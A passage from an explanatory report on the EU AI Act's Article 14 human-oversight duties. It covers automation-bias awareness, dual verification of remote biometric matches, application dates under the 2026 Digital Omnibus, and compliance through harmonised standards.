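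The requirement on automation bias is only that people remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. Someone can be aware of this tendency and still rely on the system too much, as the medical students in the prescribing experiment did. A signed training record may help show awareness, but it is poor evidence of effective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes that the benefits of training people to oversee AI systems seem inconsistent.

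Article 14 also has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

None of these duties applies yet. Under the European Union's 2026 Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

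The amended Act also requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and provides for Commission guidelines on applying the requirements. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that European standards will set out how providers can comply. Once the EU publishes these standards in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them will be presumed to meet the obligations they cover.
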